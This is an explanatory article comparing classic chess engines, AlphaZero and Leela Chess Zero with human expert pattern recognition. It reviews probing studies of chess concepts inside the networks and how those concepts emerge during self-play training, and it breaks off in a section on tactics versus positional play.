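# Chess concepts in game-playing neural networks compared with human expert pattern recognition

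## How chess engines, neural networks and human masters choose a move

Both players in a chess game see the whole position, and chance plays no part once the game has begun. Programs can therefore play by calculating, and for half a century nearly every strong program did. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. At its centre is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Researchers have since found that activity inside such networks corresponds to ideas familiar to human players, such as the safety of the king. Psychologists have studied how masters choose a move since the 1940s. The two sets of findings can be compared, but the meaning of a comparison depends on how each kind of player chooses a move.

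### Minimax search and the classic engine

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) laid out the scheme that engines followed for decades. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions there by a rough rule, and reasons backwards from the scores to choose a move. Because every game must end, a program that traced every possible line to its last move would play perfectly, but there are about 10¹²⁰ lines, and a machine that traced one per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

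This backwards reasoning is called minimax. Suppose that White can choose between two moves, A and B, and that positive scores favour White. After A, Black's replies lead to positions worth +3 or −5. After B, they lead to +1 or 0. Black will pick whichever reply is worst for White, so A is worth −5, B is worth 0, and White plays B. The +3 is the highest score in the tree, but it doesn't affect the choice because White could reach it only if Black chose the worse reply. When the program looks further ahead, it repeats this step back to the current position, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

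Looking ahead is difficult because the number of possible lines grows so quickly. Programmers call one move by one side a ply. With about 35 legal moves at every turn, two plies produce 1,225 lines, four plies (two moves by each side) about 1.5 million, and six plies 1.8 billion. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives the general rule that a tree w moves wide and d plies deep has wᵈ end points.

Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the program examines B first and finds that it is worth 0, then turns to A and finds the reply worth −5. Black can hold White to −5 or worse after A, which is less than B's 0, so the program can reject A without scoring Black's other reply. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two bounds, alpha and beta, that the program keeps on the scores still worth considering. It always gives the same value as plain minimax, but the saving depends on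 the order in which the program examines moves. If it had begun with A, it would have had to score all four positions. If it examines the best move first at every turn, pruning cuts the 1.5 million end points of the four-ply tree to 2,449, according to Plaat's formula. Good programs come close to this ideal and can search roughly twice as deep as plain minimax with the same amount of computation.

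The scores come from an evaluation function, a rule that rates a position without looking further ahead. Shannon's sample function counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off 0.5 for each badly placed pawn (doubled, isolated or backward), adds 0.1 for each legal move, and subtracts the opponent's total. A player with a rook against a bishop, one isolated pawn to the opponent's none and six more legal moves would score 2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1. A rule like this misleads in the middle of an exchange. When White's queen captures Black's, White is a queen ahead for one ply, until Black recaptures. Engines therefore search past the fixed depth until no captures or checks are pending, and only then apply the function.

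Working engines also depart from the textbook picture by searching some lines more deeply than others. Shannon expected a program that searched every line to the same depth to be slow and weak, and preferred one that followed checks, captures and threats further than quiet moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar approach in Stockfish, the engine that won the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish extended promising lines, cut others short by rules of thumb, and used a prepared opening book and tables of solved endgames. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum of features that people had devised, including mobility, king safety and possession of both bishops. Researchers later used those features as a list of human concepts to look for in neural networks. More recent versions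 of Stockfish have kept the search but changed the scoring. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), Stockfish 16 rates positions with a fast, specialised neural network trained on the scores of an earlier, hand-written version.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero uses neither a hand-written evaluation function nor alpha-beta search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes its network, which takes as input a stack of 8×8 grids of numbers. Twelve grids use ones and zeros to mark where each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand, and a few others record repetitions, castling rights and move counts. The stack also includes the piece and repetition grids for the seven preceding positions, which brings the total to 119 grids, none of which explicitly encodes mobility,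 threats or weak pawns.

The input then passes through twenty layers. Each layer combines the numbers for a square with those for nearby squares and adds the result to its input, so information needs several layers to cross the board. Each layer outputs 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in all, called its activations. Researchers look for human concepts in these activations, usually with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a concept from a weighted sum of them.

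The network ends in two branches. The policy output gives a probability for every legal move. The value output estimates how the game will end, as a single number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). It serves as an evaluation function, but its terms were not written by hand.

AlphaZero uses the network's policy and value outputs to steer a Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. The search builds a tree of possible lines one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and works down the tree, favouring moves with a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network computes a policy and a value for that position in one pass, and the program includes that value in the running average of every move along the path.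 After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has visited most.

The search averages the values of positions, whereas minimax takes the highest or lowest value. If the search had visited Black's two replies to move A equally often, A would be worth −1, halfway between +3 and −5. But it chooses Black's moves from Black's point of view, so later simulations increasingly go to the reply worth −5, and the average falls towards the minimax value. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the errors in its estimates tend to cancel over many positions, whereas minimax can carry the largest error to the top of the tree. AlphaZero's search is also far more selective, examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In the same paper, Silver and colleagues call this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach".

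Training started from random parameters. The program played both sides of each game and ran 800 simulations for every move. When a game ended, the result z was −1, 0 or +1, and for each position the search had left behind a list π of the share of visits that each move received. The training procedure then adjusted the network's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

l = (z − v)² − π · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

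The first term pulls the value output v towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy output **p** towards the share of search visits each move received, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. The updated network then guided the search in the next games. Since the search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, training the policy to match the search improves it, and a better policy in turn improves the search. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 44 million games in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match between them it won 28 games and lost none.

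AlphaZero trained without human games. DeepMind supplied little beyond the rules and a network whose layout matches the grid of the board, so any human concepts in its activations cannot have come from imitating human play. The policy output learns from the results of search, which matters as much for a comparison with people, because what looks like AlphaZero's intuition is partly a compressed record of earlier calculation.

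### The network alone and the network with search

Much of the research on how chess networks work internally uses Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero whose networks anyone can download. The project spreads self-play over many computers, which download the latest network, play games with it and send them back as training data for the next one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the policy output learns from the search's visit counts and the value output from the game's result, as in AlphaZero. Newer Leela networks are transformers, in which a single layer can pass information between any two squares. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength and brought it tournament victories over Stockfish.

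Elo is the usual scale of playing strength. A player who leads by d points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a point, so a 200-point lead gives about 76% and a 400-point lead about 91%. Monroe and colleagues give a range from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of opponents. For example, a network that Ruoss and colleagues entered on the website Lichess earned 2299 against other programs and 2895 against people.

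The same paper reports a tournament that shows how much of a program's strength comes from its network and how much from its search. AlphaZero and Leela each played in three versions: with the policy output alone, with the value output alone, and as full programs with 400 simulations per move.

| Program | Policy output alone | Value output alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
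| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's rating, so the full program should score about 98% against its policy network alone. On a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, the policy network alone solved 56% and the full program 96%. Search adds less to Leela's rating, 566 points, and Leela's policy network alone comes within 200 points of AlphaZero with search. Because the two programs differ in training and design, comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

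Playing from the value output "alone" amounts to a search one ply deep, because the program has to try every legal move, evaluate each resulting position and pick the best. Only the policy column shows searchless play in the strict sense of a single pass through the network. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained themselves, a transformer that learned to predict Stockfish's ratings of moves in positions from human games, also runs once for each legal move. It reached 2299 in the same tournament. Even in a single pass, the layers might represent future moves internally before the network produces an answer.

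Claims about "AlphaZero" often concern only one of its two parts, the network or the tree search. McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts in the network and left out the tree search because they wanted to study the intuitive part of chess play. Their findings therefore describe a much weaker player than the full program that beat Stockfish. *Road to Perfection* (2021), a study of Leela in endgames with three or four pieces, counts the errors of the raw policy and of the full program separately.

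### Recognition and calculation

Human play has a similar division, and there are two accounts of what makes a master strong. According to one, masters have stored a great many familiar arrangements of pieces through long practice (psychologists call the basic units chunks), and recognising them brings promising moves to mind almost at once. According to the other, masters calculate more lines than weaker players, or longer ones, and judge better where they lead. The accounts are compatible, and the dispute is mostly over how much of the master's advantage each explains. Shannon combined them in 1950, writing that a master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, and that a resemblance to one of them directs the calculation towards lines that are likely to work. He took his evidence on calculation from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked masters to think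 aloud over a position. In the example Shannon reproduced, the master went through sixteen lines and considered 44 positions.

How human a network looks therefore depends on which account of human play it is compared with. A policy output that picks a strong move in one pass, without following lines, matches recognition fairly well but calculation poorly. AlphaZero does follow lines when its search is switched on, but its 800 simulations per move are many times the 44 positions de Groot's master considered and far fewer than Stockfish's millions. Judgements of failure also depend on the comparison. A bare network that overlooks a short forced mate seems broken compared with a minimax program, which cannot miss one within its search depth, but fairly ordinary compared with a club player short of time. It remains an open question whether networks should be judged against textbook minimax search,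 the trained perception of human experts, or some mixture of the two.

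## Finding human chess concepts inside trained networks

AlphaZero outputs a policy and a value but no reasons for them. McGrath and colleagues looked for reasons in the activations of the preceding layers. For the 2022 version of their study, published in PNAS, they assembled 209 chess concepts as short computer programs and tested how well a linear probe could predict each concept from each layer's activations.

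### How a linear probe works

A concept in this sense is any function that takes a position and returns a number. "Has a bishop pair" returns 1 if the side to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Ninety-three of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8. Its "threats" part rewards attacks on undefended or more valuable pieces. "King safety" compares the attackers around a king with the pawns that shelter it, and "imbalance" compares combinations of pieces, so that two bishops count for more than a bishop and a knight. McGrath and colleagues programmed the other 116 themselves. Most of these are simpler facts about the board, such as forks, pins, isolated pawns, or whether a player can capture the enemy queen.

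The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers trained most probes on 100,000 positions, tuned them on another 30,000 and tested them on a further 30,000. For yes/no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing would be right half the time.

Each position then goes through the network, whose parameters stay fixed, and the researchers record the activations **z** at each of its twenty layers. The probe's prediction is a weighted sum of these, **w** · **z** + b. Fitting the probe means finding the weights **w** and the constant b that make the following quantity as small as possible over N training positions:

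(1/N) Σ (**w** · **z**ₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

Here cₙ is the concept's true value in position n, so the first part is the average squared error. The second part penalizes nonzero weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations. For yes/no concepts, a function first converts the weighted sum into a probability. Each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint has its own probe. Comparing checkpoints shows when a concept becomes readable during training.

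The score on the test positions is r², which compares the probe's errors with those of a lazy rival that always guesses the average:

r² = 1 − Σ (true value − prediction)² / Σ (true value − average)²

Suppose a concept has the values 0, 2 and 4 in three positions, and the probe predicts 0.5, 2 and 3.5. Its squared errors are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which total 0.5. Always predicting the average value, 2, would give squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, which total 8. The probe's score, r², is therefore 1 − 0.5/8, or about 0.94. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0. Yes/no concepts use a matching scale, on which 50% correct counts as 0 and 90% as 0.8.

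A probe can score well even if the network has learned nothing, so McGrath and colleagues ran three comparisons. They fitted probes to the raw input to measure how well a concept could be predicted without the network. They fitted probes to an untrained network, because its thousands of random combinations of the input may already make a concept easier to predict. Finally, they replaced the concept with a random number for each position, which no probe could predict.

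The random numbers are a weak control because nothing could predict a fresh random number for an unseen position, so a score near zero was guaranteed unless test positions had leaked into the training set. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a harder control for language models. It gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears again, so a powerful probe can memorise the labels and do well on new sentences. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random labels. A probe that gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one has a selectivity of only 5 points, and most of its accuracy may come from the probe's own learning rather than from what the network represents. They found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar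 accuracy, which supports McGrath and colleagues' choice of a linear probe. The main evidence that AlphaZero's training matters is still the comparison with the raw input and the untrained network.

### What the probes found in AlphaZero

Many concepts were barely readable from the input or the untrained network. In the trained network, accuracy rose over the first layers and levelled off at about the tenth. Predictions of Stockfish's total score, which combines all the parts of its evaluation function, reached an r² above 0.75 by layer 10. A second training run gave much the same results. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) repeated the analysis on Leela networks with AlphaZero's architecture and found comparable results.

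The rise is gradual partly because each step of the computation combines only neighbouring squares. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using concept labels. They found a pattern in the first layer that marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third layer that counted how many enemy pieces could reach each square. They could not interpret most of the patterns in the later layers.

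Mate threats became steadily easier to detect in the activations through the network's layers. The program for this concept returns "yes" when the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. The activations therefore carry information about a move that nobody has played yet, which suggests at least one move of look-ahead. This doesn't show whether a network uses such information to choose its own move, which researchers have since tested by altering Leela's activations.

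Some concepts never became readable to the probes, and a disproportionate number of them concerned pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a player's only bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on weights is responsible, because pawns are numerous and a probe has to spread its weights over many squares to count them. The results for material support this explanation and show that a probe can miss a quantity that is certainly present. The difference in material between the two sides can be calculated from the input grids by simple arithmetic, but this takes about 600 weights, one for each piece type on each square where it can stand. The probes could read each side's material from the input but not the difference. A rough count is probably good enough for one side's total, which shrinks steadily as pieces leave the board, but not for the small gap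 between the two totals.

Scores for threats, material and imbalance instead peaked at an early layer of the trained network and then dropped sharply. By the last layer, the probes could not detect imbalance at all. In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value output from six Stockfish concepts, and imbalance received a weight close to zero. They suggest that the network either uses such information in an intermediate step and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

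Their most interesting evidence came from the probe's mistakes. They examined the worst 0.05% of errors made by the layer 10 probe for Stockfish's total score, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe's estimate was better for White than Stockfish's score, and White could capture Black's queen. Halfway through an exchange of queens, Stockfish's evaluation function counts White as a queen down because the engine's search will handle the recapture. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange and rely on the network's value, so the network itself has to account for the recapture. Although the probe was trained to predict Stockfish's score, the activations pulled its estimate towards the outcome of the exchange.

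This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that McGrath and colleagues examined, so they did not choose it for its striking results. The list could also have a more ordinary explanation. Players who are simply a queen down usually resign, so many queen-down positions in a database of human games will be halfway through an exchange, and any probe that underestimated large deficits would produce a similar list. However, the researchers found many clusters of positions with extreme scores that contained no outliers, which counts against this explanation. Comparing queen-down positions with and without a recapture would test it more directly.

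### From readable to used

A high r² shows that a probe can recover a concept from the activations, but not that the network relies on the concept, or even that it represents that concept rather than a closely correlated one. Positions with an unsafe king also tend to have open lines and enemy pieces nearby, so a probe trained on king safety may detect those features instead. Testing on held-out positions doesn't rule this out, because the same correlations appear there.

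The usual remedy is to change one concept at a time and observe the effect, but this is hard to do in chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. Moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so removing the concept "can capture the queen" also introduces "in check". Altering the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and the output of its later layers may then be meaningless.

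In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) investigated whether a network uses concepts by testing its play. They studied an AlphaZero-type program that plays Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, each trying to join two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. Hex players have names for useful patterns. A bridge, for example, is a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. The study covered nine such concepts.

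For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, with the pattern present in some and its pieces scattered in the rest, and trained linear probes on the network's activations. As a stricter control than random numbers, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved all the information but destroyed anything that would make sense in Hex, and trained a second set of probes. The difference in accuracy, called selectivity, measures what the network adds by processing real Hex positions. The control mattered for two patterns along the edge of the board. Both sets of probes detected them easily, so selectivity was low, perhaps because edge patterns come in few variations.

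The tests of play used 100 boards per concept, each set up so that only the right reply would win. In the bridge test, White fills one of the two cells, and Black can win only by filling the other. By the end of training, the program passed the tests for all the patterns that help a player connect. A program with tree search could pass by calculation alone, but the policy output also improved on these tests without search.

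Results were worse for dead cells, which cannot affect the outcome whoever fills them. This concept was harder to detect with probes, and in a quarter of the tests the trained program still wasted a move on such a cell. That makes sense given how it was trained, since a wasted move carries no penalty when the game is already won. Human players learn to recognise dead cells because it saves them effort, which the program's training did not reward.

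Readability and use went together across these concepts, but Lovering and colleagues did not show that one caused the other. They did not check, for instance, whether the program misplayed the boards on which the probe failed. In every test, the right move also interrupted a chain that was about to win, so a program could have learned that general rule instead of the separate patterns. The study still tests more than probing alone does, because a network that stored the bridge pattern without using it would have failed the tests.

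### Do human concepts fade in the deeper layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) study the searchless transformer built by Ruoss and colleagues. They report that human concepts are readable in its early layers and fade with depth, as McGrath and colleagues had seen with a few concepts. They interpret this fading as a drift towards "alien representations" and argue that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than on an abstract grasp of the concepts.

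Lomasov and colleagues used labels from human experts. The Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions sorted by theme, supplied six concepts, including knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) and control of the centre. They then added 240 positions, 40 per concept, labelled by experts rated above 2200. These positions came from games of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start, which makes memorised openings useless.

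The researchers took activations from layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network and applied three kinds of probe. The first searches for a concept vector, a direction in the activations along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. The second is logistic regression, a standard yes/no probe of the kind used on AlphaZero. The third is a small neural network that combines activations from all 79 tokens, the units in which the transformer reads a position and a move. On ordinary positions, the logistic regression probe's accuracy fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% at layer 15.

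To test for memorisation, Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on ordinary positions and tested them on Chess960. They report that accuracy dropped by 10–20%.

| Concept | Concept vector | Standard probe | All-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3 → 76.5 | 77.0 → 72.5 | 63.4 → 56.2 |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6 → 75.8 | 77.2 → 70.4 | 65.3 → 59.2 |
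| Centre control | 77.2 → 72.9 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 57.2 → 51.9 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 → 72.4 | 79.6 → 67.9 | 62.3 → 53.1 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 → 71.3 | 72.9 → 63.3 | 59.8 → 53.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 → 74.6 | 81.8 → 72.6 | 66.8 → 56.7 |

These figures don't support the headline. The drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6, and only four of the eighteen reach 10. As a share of the original accuracy, they range from 2% to 15%. Accuracy fell in every case, so the effect is probably real, but it is modest and the samples are small. If each set of 40 examples had 40 counterexamples, the average drop would be about six positions.

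A drop in performance on Chess960 is also not clear evidence of memorisation by the network. The probe was trained on ordinary positions too, and it may have picked up features that usually accompany a knight outpost in ordinary games but not in Chess960. If that fully explained the drop, a probe trained on Chess960 should do better there. Lomasov and colleagues tried this, and the standard probe did worse on all six concepts. But it had 1,024 weights to fit and at most 240 labelled training positions, so the result is weak evidence either way. Human masters also lose most of their advantage in remembering a position when the pieces are scrambled, so weaker performance on unfamiliar arrangements would not by itself distinguish the network from people.

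The fall in accuracy with depth is larger but hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of probing in language models, reviews work on the method and states as a general rule that a failed probe shows only that the property isn't linearly readable where the researcher looked. Lomasov and colleagues' first two probes read activations from a single token, the one from which the network produces its output for the chosen move. By layer 15 of 18, those activations need to hold information about how good that move is. There is no obvious reason for them to record separately whether the position contains a knight outpost, even if the outpost affected the evaluation in earlier layers. The third probe covered all the tokens, but its failures are weaker evidence because it was the least accurate of the three even on ordinary positions.

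Linear probes can miss information in a network if their labels do not match how the network encodes it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an example from the board game Othello, in which researchers first failed to read the state of the board from a network with linear probes. The probes worked once the researchers labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. This encoding suits a network that predicts moves for both sides in turn.

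In AlphaZero's final layers, as with material on the input grids, each side's score seems much easier to read than the difference between the two. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which introduced the concept-vector method that Lomasov and colleagues adapted, tested vectors for Stockfish's bishop ratings in these layers. Vectors for one side's rating put 90–100% of the comparisons in the right order, but vectors for the difference between the two sides' ratings did so for only 40–80%.

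The depth at which a concept is most readable also depends on the concept. Lovering and colleagues found that patterns in Hex were most readable in the final layers when they would win the game at once, and in the middle layers when they had only long-term value. They suggest that this is because the short-term patterns bear directly on the next move, or because recognising them takes information from the whole board. AlphaZero fits this description fairly well, since mate threats keep getting easier to read in later layers while imbalance gets harder. All six of Lomasov and colleagues' concepts are strategic, so the Hex results would lead us to expect them to become less readable towards the output. If they had included checks or forks, they could have tested whether the later layers lose human concepts in general or shift towards choosing a move.

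*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) suggests that deep layers handle even familiar ideas. Litman studied Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. He switched off its 128 attention heads (the components that pass information between squares) one at a time and measured how much the network's preference for a given move changed. For knight forks of king and queen, the average depth of the heads that affected this preference increased by 0.88 of a layer, out of eight, as the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500. The network therefore relied more on its deeper layers when imitating stronger players, even for a tactic that beginners learn. This method tests which components the network uses, rather than what information can be read from them, but it doesn't show which concepts those components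 encode.

These results make re-encoding or ordinary discarding a better explanation of the fading than alien thought. The failure of six probes cannot show that a layer is alien, which would require finding something in it that matters for play and has no human counterpart. Alien thought remains possible, because much of the later layers is unexplained. Newer methods start from the activations and identify what they respond to, instead of starting from a list of labels. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies this approach to Leela, on the grounds that networks compress many features into shared activations, where a search for one concept at a time can miss them. Monroe and colleagues used a related technique in Maia-3 to find features that match forks and pins and respond most strongly on the squares involved.

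### Engine code as a stand-in for human concepts

Apart from Lomasov and colleagues' six themes, the "human" chess concepts in these probing studies are mostly taken from engine code. Stockfish's programmers wrote its king-safety formula to help the engine win games, not to describe how people judge a king's safety. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that using Stockfish 8 as the standard is arbitrary and that no grandmaster's judgement is equivalent to its evaluation function. Only eight of their 209 concepts record something a person did, which is whether the player went on to capture on a particular square. Programs compute the rest from the board. Even the experts' labels in the Chess960 study record which theme a position illustrates, not what a player notices in it or how quickly.

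This limits how much the probes can help us compare networks with people. Stockfish 8 has the probed concepts built in, yet it is the standard example of a minimax search program. Finding the same concepts in AlphaZero therefore can't show that AlphaZero resembles human perception more than it resembles a classic engine. Some of the overlap probably comes from chess itself, since any strong player, human or machine, has to detect that a queen is about to be captured.

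Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, tested how well hand-written chess concepts explain the evaluations of a neural network. They studied Stockfish 14.1, which included both a hand-written evaluation function and a small neural network that had made the engine much stronger. They scored 100,000 positions with both and report that a weighted sum of the hand-written concepts explains less than 50% of the variation in the network's scores. Their breakdown of the explained variation by concept suggests a higher figure, because the shares add up to about 75% for the network. For the hand-written function they add up to 100%, as expected. On either figure, the hand-written concepts leave a substantial part of the network's evaluation unexplained.

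The gap is clearest for king safety, which accounts for 8.6% of the variation in the hand-written scores but only 1.9% in the network's. Probes of the network's first hidden layer also matched it poorly. The network does assess king safety, but not by Stockfish's formula, which was the only thing the probe could detect. When Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who had a clear advantage, they found that the hand-written function often overrated the danger of an immediate attack on the king by a rook or queen. The network evaluated such attacks more realistically, and it also detected forks, mating attacks and promoting pawns that the hand-written function would have needed search to find.

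The same breakdown helps interpret AlphaZero's r² of 0.75 for Stockfish's total score. In Stockfish 14.1's hand-written function, material alone accounts for 57% of the variation. The figure may differ for Stockfish 8 and for human games, but a probe could probably reach much of the 0.75 by detecting little more than which side has extra pieces. The more specific results, such as those on mate threats, are better evidence that AlphaZero encodes anything subtle.

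*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) used Stockfish 8's concept definitions to label 200,000 positions, found the matching directions in a Leela network with probes, and had a language model write commentary based on the concepts that ranked highest for each move. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested how well such explanations generalise by converting each commentary into short programs and scoring them. The Leela-based commentary scored 0.051, barely above the 0.031 of a baseline without the probes, while a method that proposed its own combinations of features scored 0.296. For one knight move, the commentary cited a centralised knight, while the other method combined material, king safety and attacking pressure. The commentary system was not designed for this test, and ranking the concepts or putting them into words may have lost information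 that the probes had found.

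## When concepts appear during self-play training

Probing a finished network shows which concepts are readable in it, but not how they developed. McGrath and colleagues therefore repeated their probes on checkpoints, which are copies of AlphaZero's network saved during training. AlphaZero learned without a teacher or human games, so the order in which concepts appeared could reveal something about chess itself. If beginners and a self-taught program both learn piece values before king safety, perhaps the game makes piece values easier or more useful to learn first.

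The training run lasted a million steps. Each step adjusted the network's parameters to fit 4,096 positions from recent self-play games. After every 1,000 steps, the newest version of the network played the next games.

### Reading the plots

McGrath and colleagues drew a what-when-where plot for each concept, a surface whose height is the probe's score at each layer and training step. The edges at layer 0 and step 0 show the two main controls, the raw input and the untrained network. The test positions stayed the same, so any change in height between checkpoints has to come from the network.

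Many of the surfaces stay low until about 32,000 steps, only 3% of the way through training, and then rise quickly. Stockfish's total score, a typical example, was barely predictable at first, but its r² began to climb after 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 at layer 10 by 64,000, and levelled off at about 128,000. A few surfaces later fall. Stockfish's material score, for example, became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Doggers's news report on the study, describes this as AlphaZero following Stockfish's view of material and then turning away from it. That is possible, but the network may instead have re-encoded the information.

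The dates are approximate because most of the milestones that McGrath and colleagues report are successive doublings, from 2,000 steps to 128,000. A date of 32,000 steps is therefore probably accurate only to within a factor of two. The dates also describe the network alone, and the full program, which includes search, may act on a concept earlier. Lovering and colleagues compared 21 checkpoints in Hex and found that the program with search began to improve on their tests of play before the probes began to improve on the same concepts. The search apparently found the right replies first, and the network learned them later as it was trained to match the search.

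### Which concepts predict the value output

To see which concepts go with AlphaZero's evaluations, McGrath and colleagues left out the activations and predicted the value output from concept scores calculated directly from the board. At each checkpoint, they fitted this formula to 100,000 positions:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The c's are the concept scores, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to +1, the same range as the value output. A large weight means a high score on that concept tends to go with a favourable evaluation. This is still a correlation, but it involves the network's output rather than just the information inside the network.

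In the simplest version, the concept values c were the differences between the two sides in numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the weight is 0.1 for a pawn and 0.9 for a queen, the ratio of the weights makes a queen worth nine pawns, while the predicted value is about 0.10 for an extra pawn and 0.72 for an extra queen. In AlphaZero, these ratios came close to the conventional piece values after 128,000 training steps, although nobody had supplied them.

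The other version used six Stockfish scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space (roughly, the safe squares a side has behind its central pawns). The weight for material grew first, mainly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, while the weights for king safety, threats and mobility became substantial only from about 32,000 steps.

The boundaries are less sharp than this summary suggests. In the 2021 version of the study, McGrath and colleagues wrote that material came into use at 16,000 steps and that space emerged late. In the 2022 version, which gives confidence intervals across three training runs, the weights for material and space both differ from zero at 2,000 steps, and those for king safety, threats and mobility do so only after 8,000. The two accounts of material are compatible, because a weight can be reliably above zero long before it is large. The place of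 space in the order is uncertain. Both versions report that mobility entered the evaluation gradually during the same period as material.

AlphaZero may learn material first because its value output is trained on the results of its own games, and material decides games between weak players. When both sides move almost at random, an exposed king matters little because neither side can organise an attack, but an extra queen helps even a player who uses it badly. King safety becomes a good predictor only once the program can attack. If so, the order in which concepts appear reflects how useful each one is at a given level of play, not only how hard it is to compute. McGrath and colleagues' data do not separate these two influences.

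Lovering and colleagues found no such order in Hex. Simple and complex concepts developed together, and even which cells touch which could be read from the network no earlier than the rest. But Hex has no equivalent of material, since all pieces are alike and players never capture them. Apart from material, the chess results look fairly similar, with king safety, threats and mobility all gaining weight at about the same time.

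### Kramnik's reading of the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, looked for the same changes in AlphaZero's play. The team took four checkpoints from one run, at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, and played a 100-game match between each consecutive pair. The 32,000-step version won every game against its predecessor. The 64,000-step version won 79, drew 20 and lost one. The paper reports 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the 128,000-step version, a total of only 80 games.

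Kramnik thought the 16,000-step version of AlphaZero evaluated material crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, while the 32,000-step version evaluated material soundly. He thought the main advance at 64,000 steps was in king safety. The 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. By 128,000 steps, he found AlphaZero much better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrificed piece, defend, and win with the extra material. He saw less difference between the 64,000-step and 128,000-step versions in positional play and endgames.

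He formed these opinions before seeing the other results, so the regressions could not have influenced him. However, the paper does not say whether he knew which version was which, so his assessment may not have been blind. His reading matches the value regression in putting material before king safety. He was unusually well qualified to judge the games, but he was the only judge, and failed attacks are easier to notice in a large batch of games than small positional errors.

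### Did tactics come before positional play?

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactical skills before positional ones. Tactics are short, forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate. Positional play builds lasting advantages, such as better-placed pieces, which may take many moves to matter.

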